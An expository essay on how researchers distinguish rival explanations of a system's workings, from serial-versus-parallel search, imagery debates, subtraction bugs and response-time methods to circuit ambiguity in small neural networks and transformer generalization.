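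Parallel and serial systems still work differently even when their equations match. Suppose each item is a letter made up of several features, and an experimenter cuts the processing short. A parallel system may then have processed some features of every letter, whereas a standard serial system can have at most one partly processed letter. The parallel system should therefore mistake more letters for similar-looking ones on the same trial. Townsend also describes experiments that slow two processes separately and measure how the delays combine. Search times that stay flat as items are added can be strong evidence for parallel processing, but times that rise in a straight line show only that capacity is limited.

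### Pictures and sentences

The match between serial and parallel systems depends on particular assumptions about how times vary and how items share capacity. The psychologist John R. Anderson made a much broader claim in the 1970s debate over what the mind stores when someone imagines a scene. Imagery theorists thought the code was spatial, something like a picture. Their opponents, including Zenon Pylyshyn and at first Anderson, thought it consisted of propositions, abstract sentence-like statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, concluded that behaviour alone could not settle the matter.

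He starts from the premise that a representation predicts nothing until a theorist specifies the processes that operate on it. Pylyshyn had also accepted this, but argued that people's memories of scenes don't behave like pictures. People can recall their living room directly from the words "my living room", without searching through a stack of pictures, and when they forget part of a scene, they tend to lose a meaningful part.

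Anderson responds with a deliberately crude picture theory. Its images are grids of coloured dots, linked to each other and to strings of words. To remember a chess position, the system stores several overlapping images, which may leave out some squares and put the black king in slightly the wrong place. It can label one of them "knight attacks king", for example, and later use that description to find the image. If each image covers one meaningful part of the scene, losing an image means losing that part. Anderson didn't believe this theory, but used it to show that the usual objections could not refute even a blatant picture theory once it had suitable processes.

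The general construction needs a rule f that turns every picture into a different set of sentences, so that its inverse f⁻¹ can turn the sentences back into the picture. Let T be any operation that the picture theory performs, such as turning an image. The sentence theory replaces T with

T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹,

which means converting the sentences into a picture, applying T and converting the result back into sentences. If the picture theory goes from picture p to T(p), the sentence theory goes from f(p) to f(T(p)). The two stay in step however many operations follow. If the sentence theory also gives each set of sentences the response that the picture theory gives to the matching picture, both predict the same response to every stimulus.

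For a figure made of dots on a three-by-three grid, the sentences could be "there is a dot in row 1, column 1" and so on. To rotate the figure a quarter turn clockwise, the sentence theory replaces row r, column c in each sentence with row c, column 4 − r. The top left dot moves to row 1, column 3, the top right. This operation gives the same result as T* without having to draw a picture.

The construction works only if both codes preserve the same distinctions. If the pictures record the exact square of the black king and the sentences record only that a knight attacks it, two different pictures can correspond to the same sentences. The inverse f⁻¹ then doesn't exist, and the theories make different predictions about what people could remember. Experiments can therefore show what information a code preserves even when they can't show its format.

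Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn published critiques in 1979, and Anderson replied the same year. The critics doubted that the construction yields a serious rival. It guarantees the right answers but leaves open how long they take, and converting back and forth would add time. Pylyshyn also held that a theory of the mind should match the outputs and the process that produces them, including the intermediate steps and how the amount of work grows with the task. The sentence theory produced by the construction could hardly meet that standard independently, because its author must first know what the picture theory would do.

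In the grid example, a system that rewrites sentences one at a time takes longer for figures with more dots, while a system that turns the whole grid at once doesn't, so timing could separate them. But a theorist could remove this difference by letting the sentence system rewrite all its sentences together, or by making the picture system move one dot at a time. Timing can distinguish the two formats only if something else limits which processes each may use. Anderson was right that behaviour can't identify a format by itself, but his critics had good reason to ask for more than matching answers.

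Anderson thought that simplicity and efficiency might help decide whether the mind has separate codes for words and images or a single abstract one. He also accepted that "decisive physiological data" could settle the question, but no one had such data.

### Rivals inside a network

Researchers know every connection in a small artificial neural network and can read or change every activation, which is equivalent to having complete physiological data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used such networks to test whether the usual criteria for explaining a network by its internal workings pick out a single explanation.

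The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. An explanation has to specify which logic gates combine to produce XOR and which neurons implement them. Researchers usually search for an explanation in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both exhaustively enough to count the results.

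In the circuit-first approach, they listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. They counted a circuit as perfect if it gave the right answer on all the test data, and found 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each of these circuits as a logic gate. An interpretation passed if the neuron's activations could be divided into 0s and 1s in a way consistent with that gate and with the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 passing interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

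In the algorithm-first approach, an experimenter starts with a formula and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. One formula for XOR is "A or B, and not both". Given the inputs 1 and 0, both halves of the formula are true and the output is 1. Given 1 and 1, "not both" is false. If the experimenter runs the formula on 1 and 0 but swaps in the value of "not both" from the run on 1 and 1, the output should change to 0. The experimenter then makes the same swap in the network by copying over the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold "not both". A mapping from the formula to the neurons is perfect if the formula and the network give the same output after the swap for every pair of runs. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate formulas and found a total of 159 perfect mappings, with some for each formula.

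Some of these thousands of explanations differ less than one might expect from their number. For another XOR network, four of 56 possible formulas fitted, and the paper lists them with all their locations. One is "not (A and B), and (A or B)", and another is "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". These are the same formula written in two ways, and the listed mappings place them in the same neurons, with 0 and 1 swapped. Changing those neurons would produce the results that both formulas predict.

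Other ambiguities arise because each interpretation has to treat every neuron as either 0 or 1. In one circuit of that network, a neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. With the threshold at −0.003, the neuron outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, but with the threshold at 0.321 it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. The circuit's 24 interpretations include both readings. A description that allowed the neuron three values would cover both, and would also predict the effect of setting the activation between the two thresholds.

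Even so, many of the rival explanations place the computation in different parts of the network, and larger networks had more of these rivals. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

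Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once from the same two inputs. The number of explanations fell significantly as they added tasks, up to four, and then did not clearly change. This is probably because a network that performs several tasks has less spare capacity to support a second explanation of any one task. Training a network for longer on a single gate made little difference. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

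These networks are tiny, and language models have a different design and learn from vast amounts of varied text. To test a larger network, Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a narrow section with three neurons per layer, where they could still enumerate circuits. That section alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if its wide part contains any valid circuit. This shows that a larger network can have multiple valid circuits, but the count comes from a narrow section much like the toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not occur in large language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why.

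The number of circuits found also depends partly on the criteria. A circuit counts as perfect if it works with the rest of the network removed, but the whole network may produce its answer in another way. Under the paper's definition, a working circuit plus one connection that makes no difference counts as a second circuit. The paper suggests stricter criteria, such as requiring evidence that the parts left out of a circuit have no effect on the output. It gives less support to simply choosing the smallest circuit, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

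Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. They cite a dispute over a method for finding where a network might store an algorithm's variables. Critics warned that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of how the network works. Its defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network. That answer is good enough if the goal is to predict and control the network on similar inputs. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to remove a harmful behaviour, because several circuits may each be able to produce it, and disabling one may leave the behaviour intact.

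### What a rival refutes

If a second architecture fits the same behaviour, that behaviour can't establish the first, but the first may still be correct. Sternberg found that response time rises in a straight line with the number of items held in memory. Both a serial search and a parallel search with shared capacity can produce that line, so it doesn't show which one people use. Likewise, a box that might add by looking up sums in a table may turn out to add by carrying digits.

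Not every rival needs its own test. The adder with a counter fits the record of fifty sums, but so does one that fails at the sixtieth sum or the thousandth, and the record gives no reason to prefer any of them. A tester who has opened similar adders and never found such a counter has a reason to consider these rivals unlikely. The table device is a more serious rival because people build devices that store answers, and its design implies its own definite prediction about three-digit sums.

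If two proposed architectures predict different outputs for some input, the tester can run that input and compare. If they predict the same output for every possible input, the tester has to look inside the system or change a part. If they also predict the same result for every measurement and intervention, like the two formulas that occupy the same neurons, they may differ only in notation.

If all the remaining rival architectures make the same prediction, people can also use it without choosing among them. For example, at 25 items a second, a search through five items should take 200 milliseconds on average, whether the mind handles the items one at a time or shares a fixed capacity among them. But someone has to choose between these two architectures to predict which letters a person will confuse when the display disappears after 100 milliseconds.

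## Deriving predictions about human response times and errors

Psychologists who study healthy people can seldom measure or change the parts they propose, so they test an architecture through the errors and response times it predicts.

### Subtraction bugs

A child answers 52 − 37 = 25 and 81 − 46 = 45. A teacher who records only that both answers are wrong can predict that the child will probably get 63 − 28 wrong too. But if the child subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, the next answer should be 45, because 8 − 3 is 5 and 6 − 2 is 4.

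An error rate doesn't predict a specific digit. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.8 to a wrong answer and spreads it evenly over twenty plausible wrong answers, each gets 0.04. An observer who knows the child's procedure can assign the full 0.8 to 45, and gains log₂(0.8/0.04), or about 4.3 bits, each time the child gives that answer.

In the late 1970s the computer scientists John Seely Brown and Richard Burton called such faulty procedures bugs, after the errors in computer programs. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who adds 328 and 917 and gets 1345. The pupil carries a 1 from the units but doesn't clear it afterwards, and so adds it again in the hundreds. A child who keeps track of carries on their fingers might do this by forgetting to bend them back. The same bug gives 1361 for 446 + 815 and 700 for 201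 + 399.

Another pupil made errors that his teacher thought were random for much of a school year. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit, so 2975 + 1828 became 3191. He did the same in multiplication, writing 4 for 8 × 6 = 48. Brown and colleagues noticed the multiplication error afterwards rather than predicting it, but nobody with only a list of his wrong sums would have had a reason to look for it.

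Many teachers and psychologists describe errors by the skill a pupil lacks. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, compares this with describing the bug, or faulty step, in the pupil's procedure. For a pupil who has trouble borrowing from zero, both descriptions predict a right answer to 315 − 117 and a wrong answer to 305 − 117. Only the bug predicts that the wrong answer will be 98, because it specifies that the pupil skips the zero and borrows from the 3 without turning the zero into a 9.

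A bug can still only summarise behaviour. The rule "In each column, write the difference between the larger digit and the smaller" maps inputs to outputs and predicts 45 for 63 − 28, whatever mental process the child uses. VanLehn warns that bugs are a notation for systematic errors and don't explain them. Brown and VanLehn call their own catalogue of bugs an "extensional, ad hoc theory" because it accounts for a pupil's errors by combining items from a prepared list.

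### How well the bugs fitted

Burton wrote a program, Debuggy, that searches for a set of bugs that reproduces a pupil's answers. VanLehn used it on 1,147 subtraction tests. It found no errors in 112 and only occasional slips in 239. It found a set of bugs for 375 and could not analyse the other 421. It therefore diagnosed 47 percent of the pupils who made more than occasional slips. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, likewise estimate that such programs fail on about half the children they analyse.

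Taking the smaller digit from the larger was the only bug in 103 of the 375 diagnosed tests. Debuggy found 134 different sets of bugs in all, and 99 of these occurred only once. A full test of twenty problems can support a pair of bugs quite strongly, even though Debuggy had 103 bugs to combine and could pick the best pair after seeing the answers. There are 5,253 possible pairs, so offsetting that choice should take about 12.4 bits of evidence. Each wrong answer that matches the prediction digit for digit provides 4.3 bits, so three are enough.

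The bugs often didn't last, however, so predicting a pupil's answers from the previous day's bugs would often have failed. VanLehn gave 67 pupils two matching tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. Thirty-five made no errors or only slips. Only three had the same bugs on both days. Another twelve got stuck at the same points both times but often got past them differently, and thirteen got stuck at points that caused no trouble on the other day. He could not analyse the last four.

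### Predicting which bugs exist

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, offered an explanation for such changes. In their account, pupils who have missed or forgotten part of the procedure reach an impasse, a step they cannot carry out, and use a simple tactic, called a repair, to keep going. Any repair can follow any impasse, unless the repair leads to something the pupil recognises as unacceptable.

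For example, a pupil working on 305 − 117 needs to take one from the zero in the tens column and may not know how. Skipping that step gives 198, and taking one from the 3 instead gives 98. Both bugs come from the same impasse, so the theory predicts that a pupil may switch between them from one test to the next. Another common bug turns the zero into a 9 without taking anything from the 3, which gives 288. This bug probably comes from a missing step that causes no impasse, so a pupil who answered 98 on one test should not switch to 288 on the next.

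VanLehn reports in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that a 1982 study confirmed the surprising prediction that one bug would replace another within a short time. Elsewhere, he says the theory predicted these switches before anyone had seen them. The order of events is hard to reconstruct, because Brown and VanLehn recall reacting with "shock and disbelief" to early data that suggested bugs could change. Still, the theory predicts switches only between certain pairs of bugs, which is more specific than a general observation that pupils are inconsistent.

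The theory also predicted which bugs should exist. Of the 33 procedures it generated, 21 were among the 89 bugs already observed, ten had never been seen, one was correct, and one was so absurd that the researchers doubted any pupil would ever follow it. The theory was harder to adjust to the data because adding a repair to account for one more bug would also apply that repair to every other impasse, producing further bugs that might not exist.

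VanLehn later built a program that learned subtraction from the examples in textbook lessons, and some of the bugs it produced were not in Debuggy's list. Based on these results, he added 44 bugs to the list and analysed the pupils' tests again. Six of the new bugs appeared in the tests, two of them in seven tests each, although three analysts had already searched the data thoroughly. Overall, the program predicted 49 bugs, and pupils showed 25 of them. Pupils showed 76 bugs in total, so the program missed 51.

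Because the program learns from lessons, we can also use it to explain where a bug comes from. Some pupils always borrow from the leftmost column, which gives 166 for 365 − 109 instead of 256. According to VanLehn, every subtraction course he knew introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the leftmost column is always the right one to borrow from. If this is the cause, pupils who first learn to borrow with three-column problems should not acquire the bug. A catalogue of bugs alone would give us no way to predict the effect of changing the lessons.

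Richard Young and Tim O'Shea built a rival model from separate rules, some of which could be altered to produce errors. *Production system model of skill-correction*, a set of lecture notes, reports that the model accounts for more than two-thirds of the errors in 1,500 sums by ten-year-olds. VanLehn objects that it produces some bugs only because Young and O'Shea added a rule for each one. For example, some pupils answer 0 − 6 with 6, and the model has a rule added to do exactly that. Young and O'Shea suggested that pupils might bring this rule over from addition, but the model doesn't explain why pupils would bring over the rules about zero and not others.

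Even a pupil's written working may not show which procedure they used. VanLehn describes two ways of borrowing across several zeros that produce the same marks in the same order. One restarts the borrowing procedure at each zero, and the other moves left along the zeros and then back. He prefers the first because it contains only one new choice between alternatives, and his theory is that pupils learn at most one such choice per lesson. His conclusion therefore depends on his theory of learning as well as on the pupil's working.

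### Additive factors

Saul Sternberg also used his memory-search task to ask whether recognising the digit on the screen and comparing it with the remembered ones are separate stages. He set out a general method for answering such questions in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969).

If recognition takes time R, comparison takes time C and everything else takes K, the average response time is

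E[T] = E[R] + E[C] + K.

A smudged digit should lengthen R, and a longer list should lengthen C. If a person takes on average 440 milliseconds with a clear digit and a list of one, 554 with a clear digit and a list of four, and 510 with a smudged digit and a list of one, then the smudge adds 70 milliseconds and the longer list adds 114. With both, the average should be 440 + 70 + 114 = 624 milliseconds.

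If people compared a raw image of the smudged digit with each remembered digit in turn, the smudge would slow every comparison, so it would add four times as much delay with a list of four as with a list of one. In Sternberg's experiments, once people had some practice, the smudge added about the same delay whatever the length of the list. This suggests that they turn the smudged image into something cleaner before they start comparing.

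The prediction depends on three assumptions:

- Each stage starts only when the previous one has finished, so their durations add up.
- Each factor, such as smudging or list length, changes the duration of only one stage.
- A stage passes on the same result however long it took.

The third assumption would fail if recognition sometimes passed on an unclear version of a smudged digit, because comparison would then be slower too. The durations don't have to be statistically independent. Even if people who recognise digits slowly also compare them slowly, the average total is still the sum of the averages.

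*The discovery of processing stages* proposes looking for factors whose effects on average response time add up in this way. Additive effects make it more likely that the task has separate stages and that each factor affects only one of them, but they don't prove it. In James McClelland's cascade model, processes pass on partial results continuously instead of waiting until they finish, and two factors can still have nearly additive effects. Researchers can often distinguish the two accounts by comparing whole distributions of response times rather than averages. When two effects don't add up, researchers usually conclude that both factors affect the same stage, but the task may not consist of stages.

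Someone fitting a curve to the three conditions above could also have predicted 624 milliseconds by assuming that the two effects add. The stage explanation gives a reason for that assumption and extends it to factors nobody has tried. Dimming the screen should also make the digit harder to recognise, so its effect should add to that of list length. The effects of dimming and smudging need not add, because both would change the same stage.

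Response times give only the total duration of all the stages. *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (Anderson, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) extends Sternberg's approach to electrical activity recorded from the scalp. The method estimates how many stages there are and how long each lasts. The researchers applied it to a task in which people judge whether they have seen a pair of words together before.

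### Systems factorial technology

If two processes overlap, slowing one of them may not delay the response. Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, analyzed such cases with a technique for scheduling projects. When a house needs both a roof and wiring, a delay in the wiring doesn't hold up the house if the wiring is still finished before the roof. Schweickert showed that researchers can partly work out which processes overlap, and in what order they run, from the effects of slowing different ones.

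In 1995 James Townsend and Georgie Nozawa published a related approach, now called systems factorial technology. It can be used when someone watches for a spot of light in two places, for example. The experimenter makes each spot bright or dim, which should make the process that detects it fast or slow. This gives four conditions, and the mean interaction contrast combines their average response times:

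MIC = M(slow, slow) − M(slow, fast) − M(fast, slow) + M(fast, fast).

The contrast measures whether slowing one process delays the response by a larger or smaller amount when the other process is also slow. If the total delay is the sum of the two separate delays, the contrast is zero.

In a worked example, both processes have exponentially distributed times, with a rate of 1 per second when slow and 2 per second when fast. A process with rate a takes 1/a seconds on average. If two independent processes with rates a and b run in parallel, the first to finish takes 1/(a + b) seconds on average. The two finishing times add up to 1/a + 1/b on average, so the later one takes 1/a + 1/b − 1/(a + b) on average.

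| Architecture | Both slow | One slow | Both fast | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, first to finish ends the trial | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | +1/12 |
| Parallel, both must finish | 3/2 | 7/6 | 3/4 | −1/12 |
| Serial, both must finish | 2 | 3/2 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, for example, the contrast is 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/12 of a second, or about 83 milliseconds. If the trial ends when the first process finishes, a fast process can make up for a slow one, so the delay is largest when both are slow. If both processes must finish, one slow process already delays the response, and slowing the other adds less delay.

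The signs don't depend on the exponential distribution. Let S(t) be the probability that a process is still running at time t. When the first to finish ends the trial, the trial is still going only if both processes are, so the contrast between the four probabilities at time t is

(S_A,slow − S_A,fast) × (S_B,slow − S_B,fast).

Neither bracket can be negative if slowing a process makes it less likely to have finished by any given time. The contrast between the averages is the integral of this product over time, so it must be positive if slowing has any effect. For parallel processes that must both finish, the contrast is negative.

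A serial system's average contrast is zero whether it stops after whichever process runs first or finishes both. The response time distributions can distinguish the two cases. If the system stops after one process, the contrast is zero at every time. If it must finish both, the contrast is below zero for short times and above zero for long ones, and the two parts cancel out in the average.

The method also predicts how the results should change when the task changes. If people first respond to a light in either place and later respond only when they see both lights, the contrast should switch from positive to negative for a parallel system and stay at zero for a serial one. A curve fitted to the response times from the first task could include a positive interaction between the two lights, but would give no reason to expect it to reverse. Townsend and Nozawa's results, from a task with two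 dots, favoured parallel over serial processing.

### When a factor affects both processes

These predictions assume selective influence, meaning that each factor affects only the process it is meant to affect. For example, dimming the left light must not change how long it takes to detect the right light. If it does, researchers can infer the wrong architecture from the contrast.

In the serial system of the table, suppose that dimming the left light also makes the right light take 50 percent longer to detect. The average response times become 2.5 seconds with both dim, 1.75 with only the left dim, 1.5 with only the right dim and 1 with both bright. The contrast is 2.5 − 1.75 − 1.5 + 1 = +0.25. The serial system therefore produces a positive contrast, as would a parallel system in which the first process to finish ends the trial.

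A much smaller effect can make a parallel system look serial. If both processes must finish and dimming the left light makes the right one take about 17 percent longer, the contrast rises from −1/12 to almost exactly zero, the value expected if the processes ran one after the other. The shared-capacity system that mimics a serial search also breaks the assumption, because slowing one item delays when its capacity becomes available to the others.

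A contrast of zero doesn't show that selective influence holds, either. If dimming the left light also delays detection of the right light by a fixed time, whether the right light is bright or dim, the average delays still add and the contrast is still zero. An experimenter would then wrongly attribute the whole delay to the left-hand process. Researchers can check whether dimming each light reduces the proportion of trials finished by each point in time. If it doesn't, the assumptions are doubtful, but a light can pass this check and still affect both processes.

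### Doing two tasks at once

When people respond to two signals in quick succession, the second response is usually late. The central-bottleneck theory, which Alan Welford proposed in 1952 and Harold Pashler developed in the 1980s, explains this by dividing each task into three stages: perceiving the signal, selecting a response and making the movement. In this theory, people can perceive one signal while selecting a response to another, but they can select only one response at a time.

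Let P, S and M be the durations of the three stages, with 1 and 2 marking the tasks, and let g be the gap between the signals. Selection for the second task can start only when the second signal has been perceived and selection for the first task has finished. Measured from the second signal, the second response time is therefore

T₂ = max(P₁ + S₁ − g, P₂) + S₂ + M₂.

If perception and movement take 100 milliseconds each and selection takes 150, T₂ is 500 when both signals arrive at the same time. Each millisecond added to the gap between them shortens T₂ by a millisecond until the gap reaches 150. After that, the second task no longer has to wait, and T₂ stays at 350.

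When the signals come together, the person has perceived the second one after 100 milliseconds but cannot start selecting a response to it until 250 milliseconds. The 150 milliseconds in between are slack, the kind of spare time that Schweickert found in overlapping schedules. If the second signal is faint and takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive, the response is no later, because the person still perceives the signal before selection can start. A delay of 200 milliseconds would exceed the slack and make the response 50 milliseconds later.

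| What takes 50 ms longer | T₂ with no gap | T₂ with a 400 ms gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 ms | 350 ms |
| Perceiving the second signal | 500 ms | 400 ms |
| Selecting the second response | 550 ms | 400 ms |
| Selecting the first response | 550 ms | 350 ms |
| Making the first movement | 500 ms | 350 ms |

A curve fitted to the times in an ordinary experiment could predict the result for an untested gap, such as 75 milliseconds, but it doesn't contain the information needed to fill in the rest of the table. If a faint signal slows the response by 50 milliseconds on its own, the bottleneck theory predicts that this delay disappears when the signals come close together, while an equal delay in selecting the response remains. Someone without the theory would probably add 50 milliseconds at every gap.

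Pashler and James Johnston tested the first of these predictions in 1989. People responded to a tone and then to a letter, which was sometimes faint. Faint letters slowed the second response less when the gap between the tone and the letter was short, as the theory predicts. In 1992 Robert McCann and Johnston made the second response harder to select by using a less natural rule for matching signals to responses. This slowed the response by about the same amount at short and long gaps. A theory that placed the bottleneck at the movement stage would have predicted a smaller delay at short gaps.

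An earlier result, reported by Lawrence Karlin and Robert Kestenbaum in 1968, was less favourable to the bottleneck account. They compared two versions of the second task, one with a single possible response and one with a choice between two. The choice version took longer when the gap between the two stimuli was long, but the difference largely disappeared when the gap was short. If choosing makes response selection longer, a bottleneck at that stage predicts the same difference at short gaps. Defenders can reply that people can prepare a single possible response in advance, so the two versions differ in more than the length of selection.

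Two tasks might also share a limited capacity for selecting responses instead of taking turns. In the example with no gap, selection starts at 100 milliseconds and takes 150 per task at full capacity. Under both accounts, all selection is finished by 400 and the second response comes at 500. If the tasks share the capacity equally, the first response also comes at 500, but with a strict bottleneck it comes at 350. Researchers therefore also need the first task's response times to distinguish the accounts. First responses often change little with the gap, as a bottleneck predicts, but in some experiments they are slower when the gap is short.

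### Near-perfect time-sharing

In 1997 David Meyer and David Kieras rejected the idea of a fixed bottleneck. They argued that people can select several responses at once, but can't always perceive or carry out several things at once, because they have only one pair of eyes and each hand can make only one movement at a time. In the usual experiment, researchers also tell people to respond to the first signal first. People may do this by holding back the second task, and how far they let it proceed depends on their strategy.

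If people hold back the second task before selecting its response, the predictions match those of the bottleneck theory. If they hold it back just before the movement, the extra time needed for a harder choice can also pass during the wait, as Karlin and Kestenbaum found. This flexibility helps Meyer and Kieras account for both sets of results, but it also means the usual experiment rules out less of their theory. The theory makes a riskier prediction about tasks that use different senses and different kinds of movement. If people have no reason to put one task first, they should be able to learn to do both without delay.

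Eric Schumacher, Meyer, Kieras and others reported such an experiment in 2001. People pressed a key to show where a symbol appeared on a screen and called out a number to show the pitch of a tone. The symbol and tone came at the same time, and the instructions gave both tasks equal priority. After five practice sessions, people were on average almost as fast doing both tasks together as doing each one alone. A curve fitted to the usual two-task experiments would have predicted a substantial delay, since delays in those experiments are largest when the two signals come at the same time.

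This is strong evidence against a bottleneck that always produces large delays. It is weaker evidence against there being any bottleneck, because practice can shorten the stage that causes it. For example, a practised person might take 100 milliseconds to perceive the symbol, 180 to perceive the tone and only 30 to select each response. If both signals arrive at the same time, selection for the symbol runs from 100 to 130 milliseconds, and selection for the tone doesn't start until 180. Neither task has to wait, even though the person can still select only one response at a time.

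To test this, an experimenter can shift one signal so that the two selections should collide. In an experiment published in 2002, Eliot Hazeltine, Donald Teague and Richard Ivry moved the signals 50 milliseconds apart and still found very little interference. They concluded that practised people select both responses at once. In 2005, John Anderson and two colleagues fitted the same results with a model that had a central bottleneck. In their model, practice had made the central steps so short that they seldom collided. In the example above, if the tone comes 50 milliseconds early, the person is ready to select its response at 130 milliseconds, just as selection for the symbol ends. The tone would have to come 80 milliseconds early for a full collision, and even then the delay would be only 30 milliseconds.

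## Predicting how neural networks handle new inputs

An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input missing from the data a system learned from, or from the data researchers first used to study it. Small neural networks are convenient for testing predictions about such inputs because researchers who build the training data know exactly which inputs are new, and they can train hundreds of networks to see how often a prediction is correct.

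### Longer inputs

Even the least detailed architectural explanation of a language model, that it is a transformer, leads to predictions. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with several attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that position and all earlier ones, then passes on the weighted average of their information. Unless the network writes out intermediate results, it uses the same number of layers to process a thousand tokens as it does ten.

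If an attention head in a transformer weights all positions in a string of 0s and 1s equally, it passes on the fraction of 1s. The rest of the network can tell whether 1s are in the majority by comparing this fraction with one half, whatever the string's length. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, is much harder to determine from the fraction. A fraction of 0.3 means three 1s in a string of ten digits, which is odd, but 300 in a string of 1,000, which is even. In the longer string, changing one digit reverses the parity but moves the fraction by only 0.001. A transformer trained on short strings should therefore generalize to longer ones more easily for majority than for parity, even if it gets both right on short strings.

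In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to extend a task to longer inputs if a short program in a language called RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L's instructions correspond to operations that a transformer can easily learn. For copying, the prediction depends on whether tokens repeat. To copy 5 2 9, a network can take the token it has just written, find it in the original, and output the token that follows. In 5 2 5 9, both 2 and 9 follow a 5, so this method doesn't determine which to output. As predicted, the networks extended copying to longer strings when no token repeated and failed when tokens did repeat.

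*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) replaced the conjecture with a theorem about an idealised training procedure. The theorem uses C-RASP, a related language whose programs count positions and compare the counts. Real training doesn't follow the idealised procedure, but in experiments on a range of tasks, small transformers mostly handled strings longer than those they were trained on when the theory predicted they would. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) took the same approach to depth, and reported that the theory predicts how many layers a transformer needs to handle longer strings in certain tasks.

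Depth matters, for example, when a transformer checks whether brackets are properly nested. They are if, reading left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. To check this by counting, a transformer can subtract the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones up to each position, then look for a negative result. The search uses the results of the counting, so it has to happen in a later layer, and a transformer with only one layer shouldn't be able to check brackets this way.

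Large pretrained models are a harder test because their training also affects which of the possible mechanisms they learn. *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (2025) found that such models were better at retrieving the token to the right of a given token than the one to its left. Further training on the task removed this difference when the theory guaranteed that a transformer could generalize the task to longer inputs. The theory was right about what the models could learn, but it would have poorly predicted what they could do before that further training.

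Current models can also avoid the limit by writing out intermediate steps or running code. A model that notes "odd" or "even" after each digit just has to update its last note, so the prediction about parity applies only to answers given without such steps. The errors that Bie and colleagues found on long sums are not a clean test of the theory, because outsiders don't know which lengths those models saw in training.

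### Predictions from the training objective

Some predictions about language models require no knowledge of their internals. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from what developers had trained the models to do, which is to predict the next word of internet text. This approach is close to Marr's top level of explanation, and biologists reason in the same way. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds in the ground and retrieve them months later, while scrub jays rely on stored seeds much less. Without dissecting either bird, one would expect nutcrackers to do better on spatial memory tasks, and they do.

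McCoy and colleagues predicted that a language model would do better when the task is common in its training text and when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. They expected a probable input to help too, but less. They predicted all three effects even for tasks where a fixed procedure gives the only correct answer, and found them when they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

| What varied in probability | Task | GPT-4, more probable | GPT-4, less probable |
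|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into a common or rare variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| The correct answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The correct answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The input | Encoding a sentence in a simple cipher | 21% | 11% |

A model's accuracy in decoding a cipher can depend on how probable the answer is in ordinary text. Suppose that a model decodes the letters imperfectly, and that the decoded letters favour the true sentence over one wrong sentence by 20 to 1. If both sentences are equally common, a system that combines the evidence from the letters with how common each sentence is chooses the true one with probability 20/21, or about 95 percent. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common, the odds become 20 to 100 and the probability falls to about 17 percent.

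A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than one that shifts each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the common cipher. When the same sentence was encoded with the rare one, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It often made mistakes of this kind.

These predictions give only the direction of an effect, but they identified conditions under which a capable model would fail at tasks that look trivial, which a list of GPT-4's average scores would not have done. An architectural explanation that predicts only "this model will struggle with unusual tasks" therefore adds nothing to what we can already predict from the training objective.

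Predictions from transformer design add to those from the training objective because they concern different changes to the input. The design gives no reason to expect a model to reverse ten words more accurately when the result is a sensible sentence. Copying that fails on longer strings only when tokens repeat is a result that the training objective gives no particular reason to expect. An experimenter can vary length and probability separately, and both accounts may be right.

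These effects are weaker in later models. According to *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), for most of the 25 possible shifts GPT-4 decoded no words correctly when it answered immediately, but its accuracy averaged 32 percent when it wrote out its steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) retested two of the three effects on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering.

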